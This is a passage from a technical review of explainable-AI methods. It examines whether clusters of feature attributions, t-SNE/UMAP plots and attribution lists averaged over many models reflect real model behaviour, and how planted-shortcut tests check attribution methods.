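The clusters in the example already exist in the inputs. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the SHAP values of two inputs $x$ and $z$ differ by $w_i(x_i-z_i)$ for each feature $i$. Clustering the SHAP values is therefore the same as clustering the inputs after multiplying each feature by its weight. Any groups in the data will still appear unless they differ only in features that the model barely uses.

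In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that several methods for neural networks, including Integrated Gradients and some forms of LRP, approximate the product of the input and the gradient. When they kept an input fixed and replaced the gradient with random numbers, the input's structure dominated the product, especially when most of the input was zero.

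A small example illustrates the size of this effect. An image has 20% of its pixels set to 1 and the rest to 0, like a digit on a black background, and two linear models have unrelated random weights between −1 and 1. With a black baseline, the models' signed attributions have an expected correlation of zero, but their absolute attributions have a correlation of about 0.71 because both models give exactly zero to the same 80% of pixels. An analyst who drops the signs before clustering would largely group images by what they depict.

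A group that exists in the data can still lead to a real discovery about the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the raw aeroplane photographs form clusters, since some show planes against a blue sky and others show planes on the ground. The neural network's heatmaps also separated some of the blue-sky images, but because of the padding. Rejecting every cluster that resembled a group in the photographs would have discarded this finding.

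### Attributions that sum to the score

SHAP values and Integrated Gradients add up to the output minus a base value, so inputs with similar attributions must have similar outputs. If the attributions $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(z)$ cover $d$ features, then

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\sqrt d\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(z)\rVert .$$

Tight clusters therefore contain inputs with similar scores, and a clustering may do little more than sort inputs by the model's confidence.

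*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* proposed clustering by SHAP values, which it called "supervised clustering". One advantage is that features measured in dollars, years or other units are all converted to contributions to the same output. The paper measured the quality of a clustering by how much of the variance in the model's output the groups explain. But cutting evenly spread predictions into four equal bands would explain 94% of the variance without using the explanations at all. A high figure therefore means that group members have similar predictions, but the reasons for those predictions may differ. The measure is fairer for the paper's own purpose, which was to compare SHAP with an older method whose attributions also add up to the output.

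The same effect probably explains much of the improvement that Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) report in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*. They had 59,077 measurement images from semiconductor production, about 1,000 of them labelled as faulty. When they clustered 20 features extracted from each image, the algorithm left 2% to 7% of images ungrouped and did not separate the faults. When they clustered the SHAP values of a neural network, only 0.1% remained ungrouped and most faults fell into a few clusters of their own. These clusters are useful for reviewing predicted faults, but they had trained the network to tell faults from normal images, so its SHAP values were bound to reflect that distinction.

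Their second case, which used 1,365 test flights of simulated aircraft engines, is clearer. Healthy and unhealthy engines were mixed in a plot of the raw features but almost perfectly separated in a plot of the SHAP values. One feature, the number of flights so far, was enough to describe both clusters. The rule "at most 16.5" picked out members of the first with a precision of 1.00, and "more than 32.5" did the same for the second. The clusters therefore mostly reflect the prediction and its main cause.

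In *Understanding Heart-Failure Patients EHR Clinical Features via SHAP Interpretation* (2021), Lu, Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees on 1,894 items from health records to predict ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. In a plot of SHAP values, patients with similar ejection fractions lay closer together than in a plot of the raw features, and men and women formed two large groups. Lu and colleagues suggest that the disease mechanisms differ between the sexes.

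The plot is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ, though they may. Gender was the model's most important feature, accounting for about 5 percentage points of ejection fraction. Even in a linear model, a two-valued feature with a large weight will split the attributions into two groups. The model also explained only 26% of the variance in ejection fraction, so its attributions are a poor guide to the disease.

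To check whether a clustering merely sorts inputs by confidence, an analyst can repeat it on inputs with similar scores. In the two-point example, every input scores 4, so confidence can't explain the clusters.

### Baselines, propagation rules and grids

The choice of reference input can create clusters even when the input being explained and the model stay fixed. *The Explanation Game* (2019) explains one prediction many times, each time against a different reference, and clusters the results into distinct groups. The paper uses these groups to summarise how the explanation depends on the reference, which is sensible. In the two-point example, comparing (4, 0) with itself gives (0, 0), and comparing it with (0, 4) gives (4, −4). If the reference varies from input to input, analysts could mistake such differences for differences in the model's behaviour.

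A fixed reference is safer, but its effect depends on later steps. For a linear model, moving the reference shifts all attributions by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. This no longer holds if the analyst drops the signs. With the reference at (2, 2), the absolute attributions are (2, 2) for every input, so the two clusters merge. With the reference at (0, 0), the absolute attributions are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the clusters stay as sharp as they were with signs. Global attribution mapping also drops the signs, which may be one reason its group sizes varied so much with the baseline.

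The rule for propagating relevance through a network can determine whether a strategy is visible. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. In the LRP heatmaps, relevance moved to the tunnel regions after about 50 rounds of training. Gradient maps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight at any stage, even though the networks did start digging tunnels. The choice of layer also matters, as it did for the planted groups of ten images.

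Shrinking the heatmaps introduces further errors. Because SpRAy adds up the relevance in each grid cell, a cue with +3 on one pixel and −3 on its neighbour disappears if both fall in the same cell. The grid's square shape may also be why the source tag produced two clusters. Padding all the heatmaps to the same shape before shrinking them would test this. Changing the grid size doesn't, because all the grids Lapuschkin and colleagues tried are square.

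### The number of clusters

Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the analyst asks for, whether or not the data contain any. When points are spread evenly along a line, for example, cutting the line in half explains 75% of the variance, and cutting it into thirds explains 89%.

The silhouette score, a popular measure of cluster quality, can be high even when the data have no separate clusters. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts the average distance to the point's own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. A score of 1 indicates perfect separation and 0 indicates none. Points spread evenly along a line score 0.63 when the line is cut in half. This matters for attributions because they often lie close to a line, for instance when one feature dominates or when confidence varies more than anything else.

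The eigengap in SpRAy is better in this respect because it can indicate a single group, as it did for the raw horse photographs. But a method that selects its own number of clusters can also find too many. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which clusters the explanations of many trained models, warns that a selected number above one is not by itself evidence of separate groups.

### What t-SNE and UMAP do to distances

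Analysts often judge clusters by eye on a t-SNE or UMAP plot. For t-SNE, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the plot can't show how strong the clusters are. The algorithm first converts the distances from each point $i$ into neighbour probabilities,

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)},$$

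where a setting called perplexity determines the width $\sigma_i$, roughly by fixing how many neighbours count. It then looks for positions on the plane that produce similar probabilities. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The plot stays the same.

Suppose all squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 9 between them. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 99 to each squared distance gives distances of 10 and about 10.4, and the silhouette score falls to 0.04. All points are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues made the same change to measurements of 2,638 blood cells and got a plot that was hard to distinguish from the original.

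A tiny change in the data can also change the plot greatly. Starting from 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues produced very different plots by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. In another test, they drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly. Adding one point in the middle destroyed the separation, because it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. They designed these changes to disrupt the plot, so random noise would usually have less effect. But distances between points tend to be nearly equal when the data have very many dimensions, and an image's attributions have one for every pixel or grid cell.

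Rare groups are especially easy to lose in a plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent. Principal component analysis, a simple linear projection, separated most of the fraudulent users from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together. A strategy that a classifier applies to 1% of its inputs could disappear from a plot in the same way.

In their experiments, UMAP was similarly unstable when the points were almost equidistant, though adding a single point disrupted it less. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises analysts to always validate UMAP findings by experiment.

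The plots are still useful despite these results. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. In the altered blood-cell data, the order of the distances stayed the same, so the islands still contained the right cells, although the plotted distances between islands were wrong. An analyst can reasonably use such a plot to decide which inputs to look at first. However, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that scientists also frequently use these plots to confirm hypotheses, in ways that can lead to spurious interpretations.

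It also matters whether the clustering is done before or after the plotting. Cohen and colleagues ran their clustering algorithm on the two UMAP coordinates instead of on the SHAP values. The algorithm finds dense regions, but UMAP doesn't preserve density, as they acknowledge, and they set it to pack points as tightly as possible. Some of the clusters may therefore come from the plot. SpRAy is better in this respect because it clusters before plotting. But Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the plot from the same list of linked heatmaps that the clustering used, so the match between the groups of points in the plot and the cluster colours doesn't independently confirm the clusters.

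*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that fits a linear approximation around each point to estimate how much the plot stretches or compresses the point's surroundings. An analyst can use this to spot distorted regions, but not to tell whether a cluster there reflects the model.

### Word plots with borrowed positions

Sometimes the positions in a plot don't come from the explanations. To compare averaging formulas, van der Linden and colleagues plotted the ten highest-ranked words for each of eight newsgroups and coloured them by class. They expected a better formula to produce more distinct clusters. The entropy-weighted formula produced distinct clusters for all eight classes, while LIME's formula did so for only some.

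But t-SNE placed the words according to their GloVe vectors, lists of 100 numbers that represent each word based on which words appear near it in a large collection of text. Van der Linden and colleagues used pretrained vectors and did not adjust them while training the classifier, so two hockey terms would have similar vectors however the classifier used them. The classifier affected only which words appeared in the plot and what colour they were.

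Tidy clusters in this plot show that a formula selects words on one topic per class. This is hardly surprising for the entropy weighting, which favours class-specific words by design. TF-IDF would probably produce tidy clusters too. Plotting its top words alongside the others would show how much tidiness to expect without local explanations.

### Controls

Several controls can narrow down where a cluster came from. The table shows how each would turn out for the two-point example.

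| Control | Result for the two points | What a cluster that passes is not due to |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster the raw inputs | The same two groups | Groups already in the data |
| Use a second attribution method | Two groups with Integrated Gradients, one with gradients | One method's formula |
| Randomise the model's weights | The same two groups for almost any weights | The data and the model's architecture alone |
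| Compare with a null distribution | Much sharper than chance | The algorithm dividing data that have no groups |
| Repeat the run | The same two groups every time | A random starting point |

**Raw inputs.** Clustering the raw inputs works best as a control when they have no groups, as in the simulation with evenly spread data. Otherwise the analyst has to compare the clusters' members as well as their number. Normalised mutual information measures how well two groupings match, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Cohen and colleagues report 0.86 between the SHAP clusters of two networks that detected 93% and 73% of a certain fault. They conclude that even an imperfect model gives useful clusters. But both networks read the same images, so groups in the images could also explain the similarity. Comparing each set of SHAP clusters with the clusters of the raw images would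 help to distinguish these explanations.

Agreement between two attribution methods means little if they have the same weakness. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree in the two-point example because both multiply the weights by differences in the input. Comparing with a plain gradient is a more demanding check, but a disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, as with the Breakout networks. LIME and SHAP also produce different numbers of groups in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*.

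**Random weights.** Adebayo and colleagues introduced the random-weights control in 2018 to test single heatmaps. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised. Its rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high for absolute values but dropped to zero almost at once for signed values. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and Integrated Gradients still showed the shape of each digit.

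Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original tasks confounded the test, because a good heatmap and a bad one may both highlight the only object in an image. When the paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. The paper still accepts that an explanation must depend on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. The test is still in use, and its result depends on the measure of similarity. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the classification layer lowered the rank correlation between heatmaps more steeply than it lowered the ordinary correlation.

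Passing this test doesn't make a method safe for clustering. If the weights in the two-point example change from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the attributions at (4, 0) change from (2, −2) to (−2, −2), and those at (0, 4) change from (−2, 2) to (2, 2). Both new attributions are at right angles to the old ones, so measured by angle, nothing of the original explanations remains. Yet the same inputs still form the same two clusters. An analyst should therefore run the whole clustering on the randomised model and compare the groups, not the individual heatmaps. If the groups survive, the model's training did not create them. They may still come partly from its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues show that even a simple convolutional network can make heatmaps look like the output of an edge detector.

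To build a **null distribution**, the analyst generates artificial attributions without clusters, applies the same steps to them (including any t-SNE or UMAP), and records how good the resulting clusters look. The clusters in the real attributions should look clearly better. The analyst can draw the artificial attributions from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. In the two-point example, dividing such data in two would explain about 64% of the variance, compared with 100% for the real attributions.

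Another option is to shuffle each feature's attributions among the inputs. In the two-point example, this creates four sharp groups instead of two, because (2, 2) and (−2, −2) now occur as well. The shuffled data keep any split that a single feature causes, so shuffling tests whether the groups involve combinations of features. The split between men and women in the heart-failure plot might well remain after shuffling. If so, it would not by itself support the suggestion that the two groups have distinct combinations of characteristics.

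UMAP and many clustering algorithms start from random positions, so a cluster that appears in only one run deserves little trust. Repeated runs are more informative if the analyst also varies the perplexity, the grid and the sample of inputs. Even then, clusters can be stable without reflecting the classifier. Cohen and colleagues clustered raw features, with no classifier involved, and the clusters had a normalised mutual information above 0.90 between runs.

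## Can an average over many models describe none of them?

Retraining a classifier often changes its explanations even when its accuracy stays the same. Many analysts therefore explain several versions of a model and average the results. The versions may differ in random seed, training data, or a setting the analyst varied during tuning.

Unlike an average over inputs, an average over models summarises more than one function. Suppose model A gives four genes attributions of 6, 3, 0 and 0, and model B gives them 0, 0, 6 and 3. The averages are 3, 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so the first and third genes rank highest, even though each model uses only one of them.

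For signed SHAP values and Integrated Gradients, the average does describe a model: the ensemble that outputs the models' average prediction. Both methods are linear, so averaging the models' attributions for an input gives the ensemble's attributions. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) reports this result from earlier work. In the example, the ensemble of A and B relies most on the first and third genes. The list is wrong only about A and B themselves, but one of them may be the model in use. The result no longer holds if the signs are dropped before averaging. If a gene's attribution is +0.5 in one model and −0.5 in the other, its attribution in the ensemble is zero, but its average absolute attribution is 0.5.

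Good models often differ in their explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used 24 data sets to compare pairs of models that predicted the same class. In 35.4% of cases, the rank correlation between their SHAP values was below 0.5. Agreement was much lower between different kinds of model, such as trees and linear models, than within one kind. Some disagreement is expected, because two models can predict the same class from different scores, and a linear model can't represent interactions that a tree can.

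### Ten thousand models of the same tumours

In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Chama Bensmail examines what averaging does to lists of important genes. The models were logistic regressions, which are linear in log odds, trained to distinguish 9,186 tumour samples from 727 samples of normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Large weights were penalised, more strongly at smaller values of a setting called $C$. For each of 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets, Bensmail fitted a model at each of 100 values of $C$ from 0.001 to 1,000, so all 100 models within a split learned from the same patients.

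Bensmail averaged each model's attributions over 200 test patients whose class was hard to predict, then grouped the resulting lists of 1,000 numbers, one per model. The groups therefore contain models, whereas the heatmap clusters in spectral relevance analysis contain inputs. Two groups here mean that the training procedure can produce two kinds of model, not that any single model has two strategies.

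The models were 98.4% accurate on average, and strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Their top genes differed much more. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised models. CCK was among them in 2 and 87 splits, respectively.

Bensmail used both LIME and SHAP to separate properties of the models from properties of the attribution method. The number of groups differed between the two methods (two in every split with LIME, between two and six with SHAP), so Bensmail makes no claim about it. But with both methods, the explanations changed gradually as $C$ increased, and most of the change happened within the range that analysts usually search.

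SHAP and LIME also measure different things. A gene's average SHAP value depends on how much the explained patients differ from the reference data, while its LIME coefficients roughly follow the gene's weight alone. That dependence can't explain the differences between models, since every model in a split uses the same patients and reference data, but it does affect which genes reach the SHAP list.

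### How the grid chooses the genes

Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts. Each drew ten splits, used ten values of $C$ between 0.01 and 10 for each split, averaged the 100 signed explanations, and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports.

This happens because eleven genes were reliably in the top 50 only under the strongest penalties ($C$ up to 0.016), and only one of the ten grid values lies in that range, so the other nine outweigh it in the average. Moving the grid changes the result, as the table shows for LIME. The last two columns give the average share of genes specific to each end that reached the report.

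| Centre of the analyst's grid | $C$ of the model closest to the report | Genes specific to the strongest penalties (11) | Genes specific to weak penalties (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

Across 350 simulated analysts, the rank correlation between the centre of the grid and the $C$ of the closest model was 0.92. The choice of centre could affect laboratory work. Bensmail set aside the 25 genes common to the whole range and kept the next ten as candidates for follow-up. On average, grids centred at 0.01 and 10 shared only 2.4 candidates. The models in the two grids differed in mean accuracy by 0.06 points, so analysts would not have noticed the problem by checking accuracy.

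Selecting genes that recur across models doesn't solve this. Earlier work on web pages kept only keywords that were stable over training runs, and many biologists use a similar rule. When the simulated analysts used a threshold of 70%, their lists shrank to 24 genes and contained none of the eleven. A gene that matters at only one of ten grid values can appear in at most 10% of the models, so any threshold above 10% would exclude it.

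### Measuring provenance

Bensmail proposes checking how much of a reported list any one model supports. If $P$ is the reported list and $T_i$ is the list of top genes from model $i$, the list's provenance is

$$\mathrm{prov}(P)=\max_i\frac{|P\cap T_i|}{|P|}.$$

In the four-gene example, the list contains the first and third genes, and each model has only one of them in its own top two, so the provenance is ½. For the simulated analysts, provenance averaged 0.82 with LIME and 0.84 with SHAP, which means that the closest model's own top 50 included an average of 41 and 42 of the 50 reported genes, respectively.

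This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the analysts had not chosen this model. Its median $C$ was about 0.02, whereas the grid was centred on 0.3. For 43 of the 50 analysts, the report mixed genes from both ends of the range more fully than any of the 100 models that analyst had averaged. A typical report contained at least 67% of the genes characteristic of each end, compared with 56% for the most mixed of the analyst's models.

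Bensmail concludes that the reported explanation doesn't describe any model whose accuracy anyone established. This is right, but a weighted average of linear models is itself a linear model, and within one split the averaged SHAP values describe it exactly. The analyst could build and test that model, but the usual workflow doesn't include this step.

Provenance was much lower in a second study. Bensmail reconstructed a workflow that Lewis and Kemp published in 2021, which predicts resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes in 915 tumours, and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. This time the average used absolute SHAP values, as the original workflow did. The closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. (This list comes from the reconstruction and is not the one Lewis and Kemp published.)

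The disagreement came from differences between the models, not from each refit having its own test patients. When Bensmail explained one model on two separate sets of 40 patients, the two lists had about 47 of 50 genes in common. When Bensmail explained two models on the same 40 patients, the lists had only about ten in common.

A comparison with chance agreement would be misleading here. Two refits typically shared only nine genes, so 23 looks impressive at 2.6 times as many. In the first study, the same ratio was close to 1. Bensmail therefore recommends reporting provenance itself rather than the ratio.

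Longer lists can also create an appearance of agreement. With 500 genes per list, two refits shared roughly 370, but the closest refit contained only 140 of the genes in the averaged list. Padding may explain this difference. If a refit uses far fewer than 500 genes, genes tied at zero fill the rest of its list, possibly in the same order each time.

Averaging is harmless when the models agree. Boosted trees trained on the first data set with different random seeds had almost identical explanations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 under SHAP. Neural networks mostly agreed too, but in 79 of 100 splits SHAP separated a small minority, usually about three networks in 100. Some of these had nearly reversed attributions. LIME found no such minority. The reversal may not reflect a difference in the predictions, because the networks have one output per class and SHAP explained only one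 of them. Adding the same quantity to both outputs changes those attributions without changing any probability.

Provenance takes little extra computation, because the analyst has already fitted the models. But a list can have a provenance of 1 and still omit everything specific to the other models, and any error in the attributions carries over to the measure. Bensmail also declares a competing interest, as patent applications cover the framework behind the study. Correlated genes are the most likely cause of the disagreement, since a penalty can divide weight among them in different ways, but Bensmail's tests don't prove this.

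### Training randomness and missing words

Language models can disagree even when they differ only in the random seed used in training. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a language model on each task. All the copies started from the same pretrained network. The seed controlled the order of the training texts, the neurons switched off during training and the starting weights of the final layer. The researchers kept only models of equivalent accuracy and texts on which all those models agreed, then explained the predictions with LRP.

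They measured stability by comparing each model's explanation $e_i$ of a text with the average explanation from the other models, $\bar e_{-i}$:

$$\text{stability}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}\big(e_i,\bar e_{-i}\big).$$

This measure is higher than the correlation between two models, because averaging removes the noise in the other explanations. If every pair of models has a correlation of $c$ and there are many models, each one's correlation with the average is about $\sqrt c$. A stability of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models.

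In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words, including "John" in one class and "James" in the other. All the models were 100% accurate, LRP gave high relevance only to the name, and stability was close to 1. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered stability slightly.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Models could still learn the task perfectly, but stability in that class fell to about 0.7. LRP can assign relevance only to words in the text, and "John" was missing, so it assigned relevance to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replacement.

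Averaging more models would not fix this, because no explanation in the second class can contain "John". The moderate agreement is also misleading. Unrelated explanations would have a stability near zero, so the models consistently favour certain positions that don't determine the class, possibly because they share a pretrained network. A method that treats each vocabulary word as a feature that is either present or absent could give the missing name a score. With LRP, an analyst would have to look at the other class or insert "John" and see whether the prediction changes.

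Stability also depended on the task, and was higher for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion in press articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the abstracts and articles also differed in length and language.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that random starting weights led to fewer near-optimal models than other sources of randomness did, but that those models' attributions often differed markedly. Having few near-optimal models therefore does not guarantee that their explanations are similar.

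### Reporting only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues propose an alternative to averaging. They consider every model $h$ of a given type whose loss is at most $\epsilon$, called the Rashomon set, and report a statement only if it holds for all of them. For one input, they rank feature $j$ at least as high as feature $i$ only if

$$|\phi_i(h)|\le|\phi_j(h)|\quad\text{for every } h \text{ with loss at most } \epsilon .$$

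They also leave out any feature whose attribution is positive in some of these models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

They illustrate the idea with five neural networks trained on a function that treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically. At an input where the two features are equal, the averaged SHAP values are 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. An analyst would rank $x_2$ first, although nothing in the function justifies this. Four networks support the ranking, but the second most accurate of the five reverses it. The partial order places both features above $x_3$ but does not rank them against each other. It omits $x_4$, an irrelevant feature whose attribution varies in sign across the networks.

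Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in the consensus partial order also holds in the averaged ranking. The average also adds rankings that do not hold for some good models. If the deployed model belongs to the set of good models, every consensus statement is also true of its attributions.

Majority votes over models can produce contradictions. If three models rank features in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Requiring all models to agree avoids this, though it may seem too strict, since one model in 1,000 can rule out a statement.

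The method can change a conclusion about race. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and compared a 22-year-old Black man with a higher score and a 54-year-old white man with a lower one. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the gap between their scores. When they allowed the training loss to be 2% higher, race contributed in the opposite direction in some models, while age remained the most important factor in all of them. The data are therefore consistent with an explanation without racial discrimination, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, because they had no access to COMPAS itself.

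The same limit applies to any audit. If a bank's model uses an applicant's race, the existence of equally accurate models that ignore race does not excuse the bank. The method also requires the analyst to choose $\epsilon$ and covers only additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, an analyst can compare a sample of models, but the next one trained might differ from them.

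### When the question is about the data

Averaging over models makes more sense when an analyst wants to learn about the data rather than about a particular model. For example, a biologist looking for proteins related to body weight doesn't want the result to depend on a random seed. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes the explanation of one fixed model from the expected explanation over all the models a learning procedure might produce. Averaging over refits on different training data estimates the expected explanation, and the spread between refits indicates the uncertainty of that estimate. But averaging can't remove an error that all the refits share. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) separates this systematic bias from the variation between fits.

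Even for questions about the data, averaging the models' predictions and explaining the ensemble is often better. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) examines leave-one-out importance, which measures how much a model's loss rises without a given feature. Suppose one model's prediction is too high by 1 and another's is too low by 1. Each has a squared error of 1, so their average squared error is 1, but their average prediction is correct. Importances calculated from separate models therefore include errors that averaging the predictions would have cancelled.

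If the models' outputs have a correlation of $\rho$ and the ensemble contains $B$ models, Paillard and colleagues find that using the ensemble multiplies the main error in a feature's importance by

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}.$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.55, so the error falls by almost half. The formula assumes squared-error loss and leaves out sampling error and errors common to all the models. The advantage is large for leave-one-out importance and for a Shapley-based measure of how much each feature reduces the loss, but small for measures that shuffle a feature and rerun the same model.

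Paillard and colleagues tested this on 46,382 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, by predicting body mass index from blood proteins. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. The ensemble's importances and the average of the individual models' importances both identified well-known proteins such as leptin. The ensemble also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, but the error bars on their averaged importances largely overlapped zero. The ensemble, unlike an averaged list of genes, is a model whose accuracy the researchers measured, and the same importances describe it if it is deployed.

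## Which tests separate a real global pattern from a false one?

A general claim needs a test that does not reuse the attributions it came from, because computing more attributions can show that a global summary is stable, but not that it is true. In the four-input example, two runs of the model revealed that it uses $x_1$, which no number of interventional SHAP values for the real inputs would have revealed.

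Many common checks do not meet this standard. ExSum's validity and coverage compare a rule only with other attributions. Randomising a model's weights shows whether a method's explanations depend on the model, but not whether a particular claim is right. Removal curves are computed by running the model, but often on the same documents that produced the ranking.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. For instance, masking words is a valid intervention for a model only if its training included masked text.

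Three kinds of test bring in evidence from outside the attributions.

| Test | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a known shortcut and look for it in the summary | The method can find a cue of this kind | The model under audit may use another kind of cue |
| Change the feature and rerun the model | The output depends on the feature | The change may alter other things too, or create an off-data input |
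| Use the summary to predict outputs for new inputs | The summary contains usable information about the model | The predictor may not need the summary |

### Planting a known shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a protocol for text classifiers:

1. Choose a shortcut, such as a special token that determines the label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the shortcut at random positions and set the labels to match. The data set grows by 20%.
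3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the words of each test text with each attribution method.
6. Count how many of the shortcut's tokens reach the top.

Step 4 establishes the right answer. On test texts where only the shortcut predicts the label, the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. No other words in these texts could have produced the high accuracy.

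The simplest shortcut was a single token that determined the label. In the second, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined it. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also scattered single special tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not determine the label. The table shows the share of shortcut tokens that reached the top of the ranking, as a range over three data sets.

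| Attribution method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, best BERT settings | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

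No method does well in every test. The length of the gradient is nearly perfect for BERT and poor for the LSTM, while nearly the reverse is true of gradient times input. Small settings matter as much as the choice of method. For example, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowers the scores for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. So a method that found a planted token in one model can't be relied on to find it in another, or to find a slightly more complicated cue in the same model.

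Bastings and colleagues scored single texts, so testing a global summary also requires running the averaging step. In the ordered-pair case, for example, every planted text contains both tokens, and their order decides between label 0 and label 1. Suppose a method gives each token a score towards label 0 of +0.5 when the order indicates label 0 and −0.5 when it indicates label 1. Both tokens top the ranking in every text, a perfect result, but their signed means are zero if the two orders are equally common. A word list ranked by signed mean would therefore leave out the only rule the model uses on these texts. Ranking by mean absolute attribution would put both tokens on the list without showing that their order matters.

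Later tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of the training images and then pasted it onto photographs of ships. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the most salient pixels fell inside it. An increase like this is better evidence than a single success, because a method that always highlights patches would not produce it.

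*Hide and Seek* (2026) applies the same idea to a global summary, the mean absolute attribution of real concepts in an image, at eleven shortcut rates from 0% to 100%. As a classifier relies more on the shortcut, its accuracy on images without the shortcut falls, and the attributions of the real concepts should fall too. For one method, on photographs of celebrities, the correlation between the two was −0.84 when it should have been positive. Its average attribution jumped at the 100% rate, although the classifier had stopped using the concepts. The method explains a classifier through a simpler substitute model, whose weights had become arbitrarily large. An analyst who saw only the high average would have concluded that the classifier relied on the concepts most at that rate.

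### When nobody knows what to look for

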